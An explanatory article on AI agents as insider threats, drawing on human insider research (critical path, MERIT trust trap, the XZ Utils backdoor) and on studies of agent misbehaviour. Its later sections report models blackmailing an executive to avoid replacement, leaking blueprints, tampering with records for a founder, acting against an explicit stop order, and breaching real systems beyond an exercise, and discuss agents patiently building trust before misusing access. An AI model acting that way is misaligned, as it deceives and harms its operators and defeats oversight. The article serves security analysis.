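# AI agents as insider threats: building trust before misusing access

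## What is an insider threat, and when does an AI agent count as one?

An insider threat is the potential for someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or people to cause harm through that access, deliberately or not. The insider may be an employee, a contractor or a business partner. Security practitioners treat insiders separately from outside attackers because an insider does not have to break in. *A critical reflection on the threat from human insiders*, by Nurse, Legg and colleagues, describes an employee whom the US mortgage company Fannie Mae had just dismissed. In the last hours of legitimate access, the employee uploaded code set to erase essential financial data at a later date.

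Organisations now give similar access to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and credentials. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes agents by their ability to carry out complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change, as well as create content. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts published guidance that lists an agent's usual parts: a language model, external tools and data sources, a memory, a way of planning, and privileges to act on other systems.

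### Accounts and permissions

Suppose a software company deploys a coding agent. The company creates an account for the agent and issues it a credential, which is a secret such as a password, key or token that proves its identity to other systems. It also gives the account permissions, which are rules that let it perform certain actions on certain resources. At first, the agent's authorised access lets it read the source code and suggest changes, and an engineer reviews every suggestion. After some months without trouble, the company lets the agent merge small fixes unreviewed, and later lets it release new versions to customers.

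These later permissions are elevated access, meaning permissions beyond those the agent started with. Permission to act with less review also counts, even if the agent doesn't gain access to any new system. The agent can now do much more harm, since a flaw in a release reaches every customer's machine, but the model behind the account may be the same one as at the start.

In security engineering, a principal is any identifiable actor that can hold permissions, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. Much AI writing instead uses the word as economists do, for the party an agent acts for, such as a software company using a coding agent. Here, "principal" has only the security meaning, and "operator" means the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it.

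### Does an insider have to mean harm?

Official bodies agree that an insider has access. They have disagreed about whether access is enough.

The US government's definition goes back to a presidential order of October 2011, which created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) and required it to develop a government-wide policy. That policy followed a year later, and both texts are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) sets out the definitions of CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insiders since 2001. NPSA, Britain's technical authority for personnel security, replaced its definition in May 2023. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies personnel security to AI, provides a fourth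 version.

| Source | Who is an insider | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| NITTF policy | Any person with authorised access to a US government resource | No. Harm may come "wittingly or unwittingly" |
| CERT | An employee, contractor or other business partner who has or had authorised access to critical assets | No. Misuse may be malicious or unintentional |
| NPSA until 2023 | A person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes | Yes |
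| NPSA since 2023 | Any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, the organisation's resources | No |
| Martin and Mercer | A person, or an "entity", that betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways | In effect yes, since betrayal means exploiting access or intending to |

NPSA gave several reasons for changing its definition. Its research had found that people with legitimate access also cause harm unintentionally, and a literature review had found that most definitions are based on access and leave out malice. The old wording also used one name for both the whole workforce, where the risk sits, and the few individuals who become a threat. Martin and Mercer object that the new definition makes literally everyone an insider, and that the small minority who pose a heightened risk need another name.

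The meaning of "insider threat" seems to have changed over the years. When Nurse and colleagues surveyed the field in 2014, they took most definitions to describe, in essence, trusted personnel using privileged access for an unauthorised purpose such as revenge or financial gain. They treated careless and accidental insiders as a separate group, though surveys found that this group caused more incidents. The older and newer ideas sometimes conflict within a single sentence. NITTF's *National Insider Threat Task Force Fact Sheet* describes the threat as coming from someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly" their access, but it is hard to see how anyone could betray a trust without knowing it.

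For people, the disagreement is mostly about whom a security programme should cover, but whether the concept applies to AI agents at all depends on it. An investigator can look for a human insider's motive in messages and bank records, but researchers dispute whether a language model has intentions in anything like the human sense. Martin and Mercer, who share this doubt, review several reported cases of AI deceit and find that most can be explained without intent comparable to a person's. This finding is hard to reconcile with their own definition of betrayal as exploiting access or intending to exploit it, which an agent can meet only if exploitation is judged by behaviour.

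Under NPSA's newer wording, an insider threat is an insider who "either intends to or is likely to" cause harm. An operator can therefore try to estimate how likely an agent is to cause harm without first deciding what, if anything, the agent intends.

The older wording has one advantage, which is that it counts anyone who already intends to exploit their access as an insider, even if they have done nothing wrong so far. A patient agent that behaves well this year to gain more valuable access next year would meet that definition from its first day, although nobody could tell. Access-based definitions group this agent with every harmless agent that has access. It is probably still best to define insiders by their access, as most official bodies now do, and to treat what they will do with it as a separate question.

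### Three routes to harm

Practitioners usually sort human insider incidents by how the harm happens. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates negligence and accidents from intentional acts, and adds collusion with outsiders and threats from contractors and vendors. A security adviser quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) uses a shorter list of malicious, negligent and compromised insiders. AI agents can do harm from inside in three roughly corresponding ways.

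An outsider can hijack the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on and gains use of the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a party with few permissions gets a more privileged one to act for it. The attacker may also be a human insider, such as an employee outside the IT group who slips an extra instruction into a routine request.

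The agent can also make a mistake, such as misreading an ambiguous instruction or sending a sensitive file to someone who should not have it. Nobody wanted the result, and the agent was not pursuing a goal that conflicted with its task.

The third route is misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI model acts on and those its developer or operator intended. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. The agent meets the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose. More seriously, the guidance warns that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities and intentions, for example to avoid shutdown.

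The line between a mistake and a misaligned goal is not sharp, and the uptime agent is close to it. One rough test is to correct the agent and see what it does next. Clearer instructions should fix a misreading, but an agent pursuing a different goal may look for another way to get the same result.

Writers on AI security disagree about which of these routes to call an "insider threat". ASD's ACSC and its partners use the term for a compromised agent that an attacker exploits. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "agentic insider threat" only for alignment failure with no outside adversary. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) is closer to the second usage, since it traces the risk to the agent's autonomy rather than to anyone's intent. The simplest approach is to use "insider threat" for all three and name the route each time.

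The remedy depends on whether an attacker has stolen credentials or the model's own goals are the problem. Replacing a stolen token shuts out the attacker but does nothing about a model's goals. However, an observer may be unable to tell the two cases apart. A security chief told SecureWorld that when someone or something is using legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell whether the cause is malice, a simple mistake or a compromised account.

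Patient trust-building, the behaviour discussed below, belongs mainly to the third route. Accidents are not planned, and although a hijacker may wait for a good moment, the agent itself is not waiting and its earlier good conduct was genuine. Most misaligned agents would not wait either. The uptime agent, for example, has no reason to behave well for a year before it turns off the updates. Waiting makes sense only for a strategic agent, one that behaves well now because this improves its chance of a later, more valuable misuse. Such an agent needs a goal that greater access would serve and some ability to follow a plan beyond its current task.

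The same pattern can also arise without any misalignment between the agent and its maker. A developer could build an agent to work faultlessly until it reaches a certain level of access and then misuse that access. An operator could do the same, for example a contractor that places its own agent inside a client's network. In both cases the agent does what its developer or operator wanted, and the victim is the organisation that granted the access. The nearest human counterpart is a planted employee, and the contractor's version would fall under what CISA calls a third-party threat.

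### The coverage gap in US rules

Most official definitions of an insider threat are about people, which hardly mattered when the definitions were written. In a June 2026 memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that this leaves AI models outside the US government's insider-risk programmes. They work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and at the AI Policy Network.

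One argument for counting AI models as insider threats has two premises. The first is that the official definitions reduce to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. The second is that AI models now satisfy both.

The evidence for access is more concrete. The US Department of War has deployed AI models on classified networks, including those at Impact Levels 6 and 7 of its scale for sensitive computing environments. More than 1.3 million people have used its in-house AI platform, GenAI.mil, and agents that staff build there may work at Impact Level 5 with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to scan for exploitable vulnerabilities. Pistillo and colleagues add that a model in such a position may gain a "special understanding" of an organisation's defences,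 which official guidance already treats as part of what makes a human insider dangerous.

The memorandum relies mostly on experiments for the second element. Researchers have observed models leaking information to outsiders, blackmailing, sabotaging work and trying to copy themselves elsewhere, and the memorandum matches each behaviour to a category of insider harm. It also lists behaviours that would make an insider more dangerous, such as secretly gaining more privileges and lying to overseers.

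The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's documents largely support the claim about coverage. They define an insider as "any person" with authorised access. Their definition of "employee" ends with a catch-all that agency heads can extend at their discretion, but only to "any other category of person" who acts for the agency. On a plain reading, no agency head could use it to cover software. Pistillo and colleagues say that most frameworks, but not all, use such language.

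The gap is narrower on the technical side. The same policy requires agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks, and an agent working through a staff account would presumably leave traces there like any other user. Martin and Mercer say their own definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person", and the government could make the same substitution. But changing the wording would not be enough, because much of what the US policy then requires has no counterpart in software: background investigations, foreign travel reports, financial disclosure, polygraph results, and signed agreements that warn of criminal proceedings. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want agencies to adapt their measures by testing models adversarially for each use, monitoring them continuously, and defining in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access.

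The gap remained after their memorandum. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld observed that the guide does not cover the risk that AI systems themselves create inside an organisation. Companies have moved faster. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that most companies in a survey of 600 security chiefs already do so. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices that three US agencies listed in October 2026 for handling incidents with rogue AI agents. Those practices are voluntary, though, while the insider-threat standards bind the executive branch.

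Pistillo and colleagues claim more than the coverage argument requires. They call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose, and in their conclusion they say the same of the models themselves and human personnel. This does not fit their own caveat that misaligned behaviour in controlled adversarial tests does not necessarily mean that models will behave that way in deployment. From real use, they cite only occasional anomalies, whereas their human examples, Robert Hanssen at the FBI and Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency, were real insiders with real access.

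Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The memorandum's comparison between AI models and cleared staff is fair on severity, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. But the memorandum doesn't estimate how likely AI models are to cause harm, or give a way to compare that likelihood with the one for cleared staff. It also suggests that the risk from AI may be higher because no programme yet exists to catch it, which is hard to reconcile with calling the two risks indistinguishable.

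The case for covering AI agents does not depend on calling them insider threats. US insider-threat rules apply to every cleared employee because of the access they hold, even though nearly all of them will never leak anything.

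## How do trusted people come to misuse their access?

Most insiders known to have caused deliberate harm seem to have joined their organisations without planning any. Something went wrong later, often at work, and these "turned insiders" misused access they already had or had only just lost. Infiltrators, by contrast, already intend harm when they take the job, and take it to gain access. Researchers have studied turned insiders in much more detail, so there is little evidence about people who build up trust in order to misuse it.

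### The critical path

Security analysts often use a model called the critical path to explain how an employee comes to misuse their access. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), Shaw and Sellers drew on earlier studies and case reports to describe four kinds of factor, which they think accumulate in roughly the order below.

Predispositions are the characteristics and history a person brings to the job, including a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgment, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, and ties to people with hostile interests. Of 24 convicted American spies in a 2010 study, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever harm an employer, and they do so only under further pressure.

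That pressure comes from personal, professional or financial stressors. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army convicted of espionage, did most of his spying during the three years in which his wife was dying of cancer. His mother had died suddenly about a year before his wife was diagnosed.

Some people under strain start to behave in ways that colleagues notice, such as arguing, missing work, breaking security rules or failing to report foreign travel. Shaw and Sellers cite a set of computer-related cases in which 80% of offenders had come to their organisation's attention through such behaviour.

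The last factor is a poor response from the employer. Managers may do too little, as when the US Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Chelsea Manning and psychological advice not to deploy her. In 2010, she gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks. Managers may also react so harshly that they provoke an attack. One company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and several years later he hacked the company. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him.

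Even someone who shows every factor may never act, because a change in circumstances or a good intervention can take them off the path. The claim about the order of events is less certain than the name "path" suggests. Shaw and Sellers support it with an unpublished preliminary analysis from 2010, and later in the same article they list the order as a hypothesis for others to test.

### The CERT and Secret Service cases

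Much of the data on turned insiders comes from the Insider Threat Study, which CERT and the US Secret Service began in January 2002. Researchers collected about 150 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in critical infrastructure sectors such as banking and telecommunications. They read the case documents and interviewed people involved. A case qualified if a current or former employee or contractor had intentionally exceeded or misused their access, and had either targeted an individual or affected the organisation's security. This rule excluded accidents and employees who had a grievance but did nothing about it.

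*A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006) sorts 116 cases by type of crime. The counts add up to 138, so some cases must appear under more than one type.

| Crime | Cases | Typical insider | Usual motive | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of computer systems | 54 | Former employee from a highly technical post | Revenge | No longer authorised: secret, shared or borrowed accounts, or an old account still open |
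| Fraud | 44 | Current employee, neither technical staff nor a manager | Greed | Own account and ordinary commands |
| Theft of information | 40 | Current employee; almost half had already accepted another job | Money, entitlement or a grievance | Own account, though half also compromised another |

The most detailed figures are on sabotage and come from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), which covered 49 cases in which the insider meant to do harm, with financial losses from $500 to tens of millions of dollars. Ninety-two percent of these insiders attacked after a negative event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute, and 84% wanted revenge. Fifty-nine percent were former employees. Shaw and Sellers report another study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents. In both studies, the typical saboteur no longer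 had a career in the organisation to protect.

About 90% of the saboteurs received administrator rights or other privileged access when they were hired, so they did not have to earn it through years of good conduct with that employer.

Some very large losses have involved long-serving employees. Cappelli, Moore and Shaw mention an employee of eleven years whose sabotage cost a manufacturer $10 million and led it to lay off 80 people, and a trusted employee who hid $691 million in losses at a financial institution for five years. Long service doesn't show that either of them had been waiting for a chance to do harm. The simpler explanation is that long-serving employees tend to have a lot of access and few people checking on them.

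### MERIT and the trust trap

CERT used the sabotage cases to build a simulation called MERIT. It uses system dynamics, a method for modelling how quantities affect one another over time through feedback loops. In *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)*, Cappelli, Desai and colleagues explain the model with a fictional company, iAssemble, and its long-serving system administrator, Ian Archer.

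The trouble starts when lax managers let an insider use the company's systems more freely than its policy permits. The insider comes to expect this freedom and takes more, which the managers also allow. In one simulation, the insider's freedom starts at the level set by policy and more than doubles in about 40 weeks. In another, a new supervisor arrives in week 20 and enforces the policy. The insider's freedom drops at once, but their expectations don't return to near the policy level until about week 92. In the model, this gap between expected and actual freedom is the source of disgruntlement.

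Punishment can then make a disgruntled insider more disgruntled. When the insider behaves badly, managers impose sanctions that take away more freedom, which adds to the disgruntlement. In the fictional case, iAssemble hires a new lead administrator over Archer. Archer responds by harassing colleagues and stalling projects, and managers impose written warnings, a suspension and a pay cut. Counselling or similar help can weaken this cycle. With little help, the simulated insider's disgruntlement rises to almost three times its normal level and managers impose two sanctions, compared with one when there is more help.

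The model also tracks access paths, which are ways into a critical system, such as an account, a password or a remote connection. Managers know about some of an employee's paths and have forgotten or never learned of others. The number tends to grow even if the employee does nothing. Security staff call a closely related problem privilege creep, the build-up of permissions that nobody removes once they are no longer needed. When iAssemble fires Archer, it disables every path it knows about. But Archer has already created a secret account and still has a colleague's password, and that night he uses them to plant code that later deletes the company's files.

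Cappelli and colleagues also tested how much auditing it would take to prevent such an attack. With "audit quality" set at 50%, the simulated attack goes ahead after the dismissal, and at 80% it never happens. The tipping point is between 68% and 69%. These figures apply only to the simulation, because the modellers had not yet worked out what an audit of a given quality would involve in practice.

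Managers who trust an employee monitor that person less. They then find fewer warning signs, so the employee seems less risky and they trust the employee more. The Software Engineering Institute (2008) calls this feedback loop the "trust trap". A related loop affects the insider, who breaks a small rule, sees that nothing happens, decides that getting caught is unlikely, and tries something bigger.

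The trust trap works the same way around honest and dishonest employees. A manager may be unable to tell the two apart, since finding nothing is partly the result of not looking very hard. This doesn't necessarily make the manager foolish. No organisation can watch all of its staff all of the time, and it seems sensible to spend less effort on people with a good history.

Modellers inferred the loop between trust and monitoring from case histories. It is plausible, but the published figures on the 49 sabotage cases don't measure how far monitoring fell as trust grew. Cappelli, Moore and Shaw report that in 87% of sabotage cases, organisations failed to detect technical signs of preparation, such as the use of secret accounts. Misplaced trust could explain this, but so could a shortage of staff or poor tools.

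The MERIT simulation is of little use for understanding infiltrators. It leaves out hiring because the events that triggered attacks did not typically happen soon after the insider was hired. It also starts with the insider already in the highest position they will reach, which Cappelli and colleagues justify by noting that most of the insiders became disgruntled and attacked in their current position.

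### Are infiltrators more dangerous?

Catrantzos (2010), in *Tackling the Insider Threat*, reports a study in which experts came to see infiltrators as the greater danger. The study used the Delphi method, in which a researcher questions experts separately over several rounds and shows them the group's combined answers between rounds. The experts never meet, which is supposed to stop the more forceful ones from dominating.

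Twelve experts, each with at least 20 years of professional experience, took part in three rounds by email between January and April 2009. They included former intelligence officers who had recruited agents abroad, fraud investigators, a clinical psychologist and managers of critical infrastructure. At first they gave conventional answers, saying that the worst threat was a disgruntled employee with detailed inside knowledge and that the remedies were random audits, background checks and monitoring.

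The respondents changed their view when they were asked to plan an attack instead of preventing one. They realised that the defences they had just recommended would not have stopped them. They also decided they would rather use an infiltrator than recruit a disgruntled employee, who might be unstable, refuse orders or ruin the plan out of spite. A background check is unlikely to expose a prepared infiltrator with no criminal record. Employers short of skilled workers would gladly hire such a person, and an infiltrator they turned down could try again as a contractor.

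The result is narrower than "infiltrators are more dangerous". Catrantzos considered attacks that could destroy an institution, especially terrorist attacks, and set aside fraud and lesser sabotage. The experts judged which kind of insider an attacker would find more useful, which is little evidence of how often either kind appears. Their answers were opinions, not based on a count of cases. Catrantzos recruited all twelve through professional contacts and wrote the questions that led them to change their minds. A different panel or different questions might have produced another answer.

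The experts also did not expect an infiltrator to spend years posing as a harmless employee, because they thought someone in a fairly junior job could learn enough to mount an attack. That may be true of a water plant or a power station, where an attacker mainly needs to get inside and look around. It is less likely where only people with a long record of good work get valuable access.

### XZ Utils

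One of the fullest public records of such a case comes from open-source software. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how an attacker, possibly several people, used the name "Jia Tan" and came to control its releases.

On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the project a small first patch, which added a configuration file for text editors. More patches followed, and Cox thinks they seem fine even in retrospect. Collin accepted the first of Jia Tan's contributions into the code in February 2022 and had accepted four by late April.

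Other people then began pressuring Collin. In April someone called "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether the Java version of XZ was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. The complaints got sharper in June, when Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

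The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses behind this campaign had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox concludes that they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

Jia Tan gained access in steps. In October 2022, Collin added Jia Tan to the project's organisation on GitHub, a site for hosting code. In November, he named himself and Jia Tan as maintainers and had bug reports sent to both. By the end of December, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published their first release in March 2023 and, two days later, arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that gave them control of it.

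Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after sending the first patch and nearly 14 months after starting to change the code directly. It went out in a release the next day, and would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Jia Tan then asked Linux distributions, which package software for users, to adopt the new release. "Hans Jansen" and several other unknown names asked for the same thing. Debian and Fedora both included the new release in versions intended for testing.

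Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by luck when he investigated why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He reported it privately on 28 March and announced it publicly the next day, before the major distributions had put the new version into their stable releases.

The patches alone can't show that Jia Tan planned the attack from the start. An honest contributor might have turned malicious later or sold the account. The invented supporters make both much less likely, because they were already active in the spring of 2022, when Jia Tan had no power over the project. The attacker's wait of more than a year after getting that power is harder to explain. Some of the changes made in 2023 prepared for the backdoor, and economic models of delayed betrayal, discussed below, suggest other reasons to wait.

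The critical path would have been of little use here, because Jia Tan had no employer or personnel file and showed none of the usual signs of strain. Collin, who was granting the trust, was under strain instead. An overworked maintainer needs help, has little time to check the helper's work, and has less reason to check it the longer the help continues. This looks a lot like the trust trap, except that outsiders were deliberately making it worse.

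### Time served and damage done

People who betray trust do not always wait as long as Jia Tan did. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union about three years later. He continued spying, with some breaks, until his arrest in 2001. Promotion later gave him access to more valuable secrets, so his long service increased the damage.

Ana Montes was an infiltrator who had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became one of its senior Cuba analysts and passed on information throughout her career there, until her arrest in 2001, so she was building trust and misusing it at the same time. A spy valued for a steady supply of secrets probably gains little by waiting, whereas someone planning a single act of sabotage may get only one chance.

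Edward Snowden had worked for US intelligence agencies and their contractors for about seven years by 2013. That year he left with perhaps the largest haul of secret documents any insider has taken. He had started his last job, with a contractor in Hawaii, only a few months earlier, and later said he took it for the access it offered. Snowden seems to have been a turned insider who then behaved like an infiltrator. He probably did not join the intelligence world to expose it, but he took his last job for a purpose his employer did not know about.

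### One path or several?

Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Some psychologists disagree, arguing that ordinary social processes, such as divided loyalties or a sense that an employer has broken its side of a bargain, can lead people with no disorder to do harm. They describe several pathways. Some employees are careless and mean no harm, some are torn between their employer and another group or cause, and some set out to hurt the organisation or profit at its expense. People can also move from one pathway to another.

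*Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*, by Allen, Parsons and colleagues, cites an analysis of an incident database in which 44% of insider breaches came from negligence or from staff using the organisation's resources for their own ends. For example, an employee who looks up a client's contact details to ask the client on a date is misusing access, but may have no grievance and no wish to harm the company.

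The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The developers of the critical path have since said that no single type of person or sequence of events leads to an insider act. They still consider disgruntlement central, and say they have rarely found an offender, even one driven by greed or ideology, who had not also become disgruntled at work. They accept exceptions, such as the US Army spy Clyde Conrad. The evidence for disgruntlement is fairly strong for deliberate sabotage by employees, but it does not support the same conclusion about every kind of insider.

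### What the case studies leave out

Nearly all of this research starts with people who were caught, often without a comparison group. Cappelli, Moore and Shaw found stressors or sanctions in 97% of sabotage cases, but their examples include getting a new supervisor, moving between departments and receiving a smaller bonus than expected. Most people who have worked for a few years could report something similar. The same slides list "unmet expectations" for all 25 saboteurs for whom data existed, a category that covers general job dissatisfaction. Researchers cannot say how much these experiences raise the risk without knowing how common they are among employees who never attack anyone. Treating them as warning signs will also produce many false alarms, as discussed later.

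Adding more cases of offenders doesn't help much without innocent people to compare them with. CERT Division's database had more than 700 cases by 2016, according to its *Insider Threat* page, but it still lacked that comparison. The developers of the critical path have begun to make it. In a pilot study, known offenders had an average risk score of 51.7, compared with 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 14.8 for employees in good standing. The result is encouraging, but the offenders' scores came from archived cases, and an investigation tends to turn up worrying details that nobody would have looked for in an ordinary employee.

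Hindsight can complicate the interpretation of even well-documented cases. Shaw and Sellers list Montes among insiders who showed concerning behaviour, because she reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting and alienated colleagues. The model's developers later used her as their example of a spy who avoids attention. Both descriptions may be accurate, since behaviour that looks like a warning after an arrest may have seemed merely unpleasant at the time.

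The bias is probably worst for infiltrators. A dismissed administrator who wipes a company's servers in anger is easy to notice and often easy to identify, but a careful infiltrator may never be found, and one who is still waiting hasn't yet done anything to detect. The XZ Utils case might have stayed unknown if the backdoor hadn't slowed logins on Freund's test machine by half a second. Turned insiders make up most of the known cases, but that doesn't show that they make up most of the actual ones.

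## Which parts of the human model fit AI agents?

Research on human insiders is about people with careers, debts and grudges, which AI agents don't have. Martin and Mercer think much of it is still useful if the comparison is limited to behaviour and excludes its causes. They take six variables from case histories of human insiders and add others, such as vulnerability and accountability. They argue that the six "also make sense" for AI insiders, but some apply better than others.

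| Variable | What it means for an AI agent | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Whether harm follows from a goal the agent pursues or from an error | Partly. Researchers can test for it, but it may not resemble human intent |
| External influence | Whether an outsider or a user steers the agent | Yes, and steering an agent may take only one message |
| Covertness | Whether the agent hides what it does | Partly. An operator can record much more of an agent's work than a person's |
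| Timing | Whether the tendency to cause harm dates from before deployment, after it, or just before retirement | Mostly, with a dispute about retirement |
| Access | The data, tools and permissions the agent has | Yes |
| Competence | The agent's skills, and so the harm it could do | Yes, though an update can change them overnight |
| Vulnerability | Weaknesses that others can exploit | In outline. Flattery can work on both, for different reasons |
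| Accountability | Who answers for the harm | No. A person or organisation has to answer for the agent |

Access is the part of the human model that fits AI agents most closely. Privilege creep can affect an agent's account as easily as an employee's. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent could also persuade a system manager to give it more access by claiming it cannot do its work otherwise. The main difference is that an agent may have very broad access in its first week, because organisations often deploy agents to process far more data than a person can.

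External influence also applies to AI agents, and it may come from a human insider. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which the founder of a failing startup asks an agent on his laptop to help close the company. The files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder, who wants the record gone. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. An agent can therefore help a dishonest employee hide wrongdoing or leak that employee's files, and its operator may not want it to do either.

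Accountability is the weakest match. A court can punish a dishonest employee, but nobody has worked out what it would mean to hold an AI agent responsible. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives the example of a harmful action that follows 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls. The developer, operator, user and tool makers all contributed, and none is obviously to blame.

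### Testing for intent

Martin and Mercer suggest that a language model's intent may lie in its design or instructions, may be implicit in a goal it could reach only by deceiving someone, or may emerge without anyone having foreseen it. None of these requires a mind like a person's. An investigator still needs a way to tell a mistake from a pursued goal. This is easier to test in AI agents than in people, because researchers can rerun an agent from the same moment and change the facts it is given.

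Anthropic published an assessment in September 2026, after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that all of this was a simulation.

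The researchers then edited the evidence and ran the models again. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it recognised as real but thought was part of the exercise. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its behaviour looks more like a careless mistake about permission, while Mythos 5's looks more like recklessness. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a technical report on the model, supports this reading. Its analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that when Mythos 5 takes some reckless actions, it is aware that they are transgressive.

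This is still far from a spy's intent. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises, and none tried to hide what it had done.

### Predispositions and stressors

Each of the four factors on the critical path has a possible counterpart for an AI agent. The predisposition would come from training. The stressor might be a threat to replace the agent, or a conflict between its goal and the operator's plans. Concerning behaviour would appear in the logs, and a poor response might be the operator ignoring it.

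Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, considers two explanations for some of Claude's earlier bad behaviour. Later stages of training might have rewarded it by accident, or the model might have picked it up from the text it first learned from, and later training failed to remove it. The researchers now think the early learning was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of the alignment training was ordinary chat without tool use. The closest human parallel is an employee who arrives with bad habits and is trained for a different job.

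The main evidence on stressors comes from experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that reads all of a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and that the company will replace Alex later that day. In the espionage scenario, Alex works for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a competitor asks for confidential blueprints.

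The researchers varied two pressures. To create a goal conflict, they usually told the model to serve American interests and then had the company adopt a more global outlook. To create a threat, they added emails announcing the replacement. They tested the pressures together and separately, with 100 runs for each model, and never told a model to do anything harmful. These are the results for seven of the models:

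| Model | Blackmail, with both pressures | Blackmail, with only the threat of replacement | Espionage, with only the goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

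The researchers also ran control versions with neither pressure. No model blackmailed anyone in these, and the only leak came in one run of Llama 4 Maverick.

These controls provide a comparison that most studies of human insiders lack. The researchers put the same models in the same office with and without the pressure, and the pressure changed how the models behaved. The models also responded differently to the same pressure, as one would expect if training gives them different predispositions. For example, GPT-4.1 almost never used blackmail when threatened only with replacement, but it nearly always leaked the blueprints when its goal conflicted with the company's.

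The operator's instructions mattered too. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, and its rate of leaking ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to protect individual autonomy. Telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37%. A similar instruction about confidential information reduced espionage less, from 96% to 75%.

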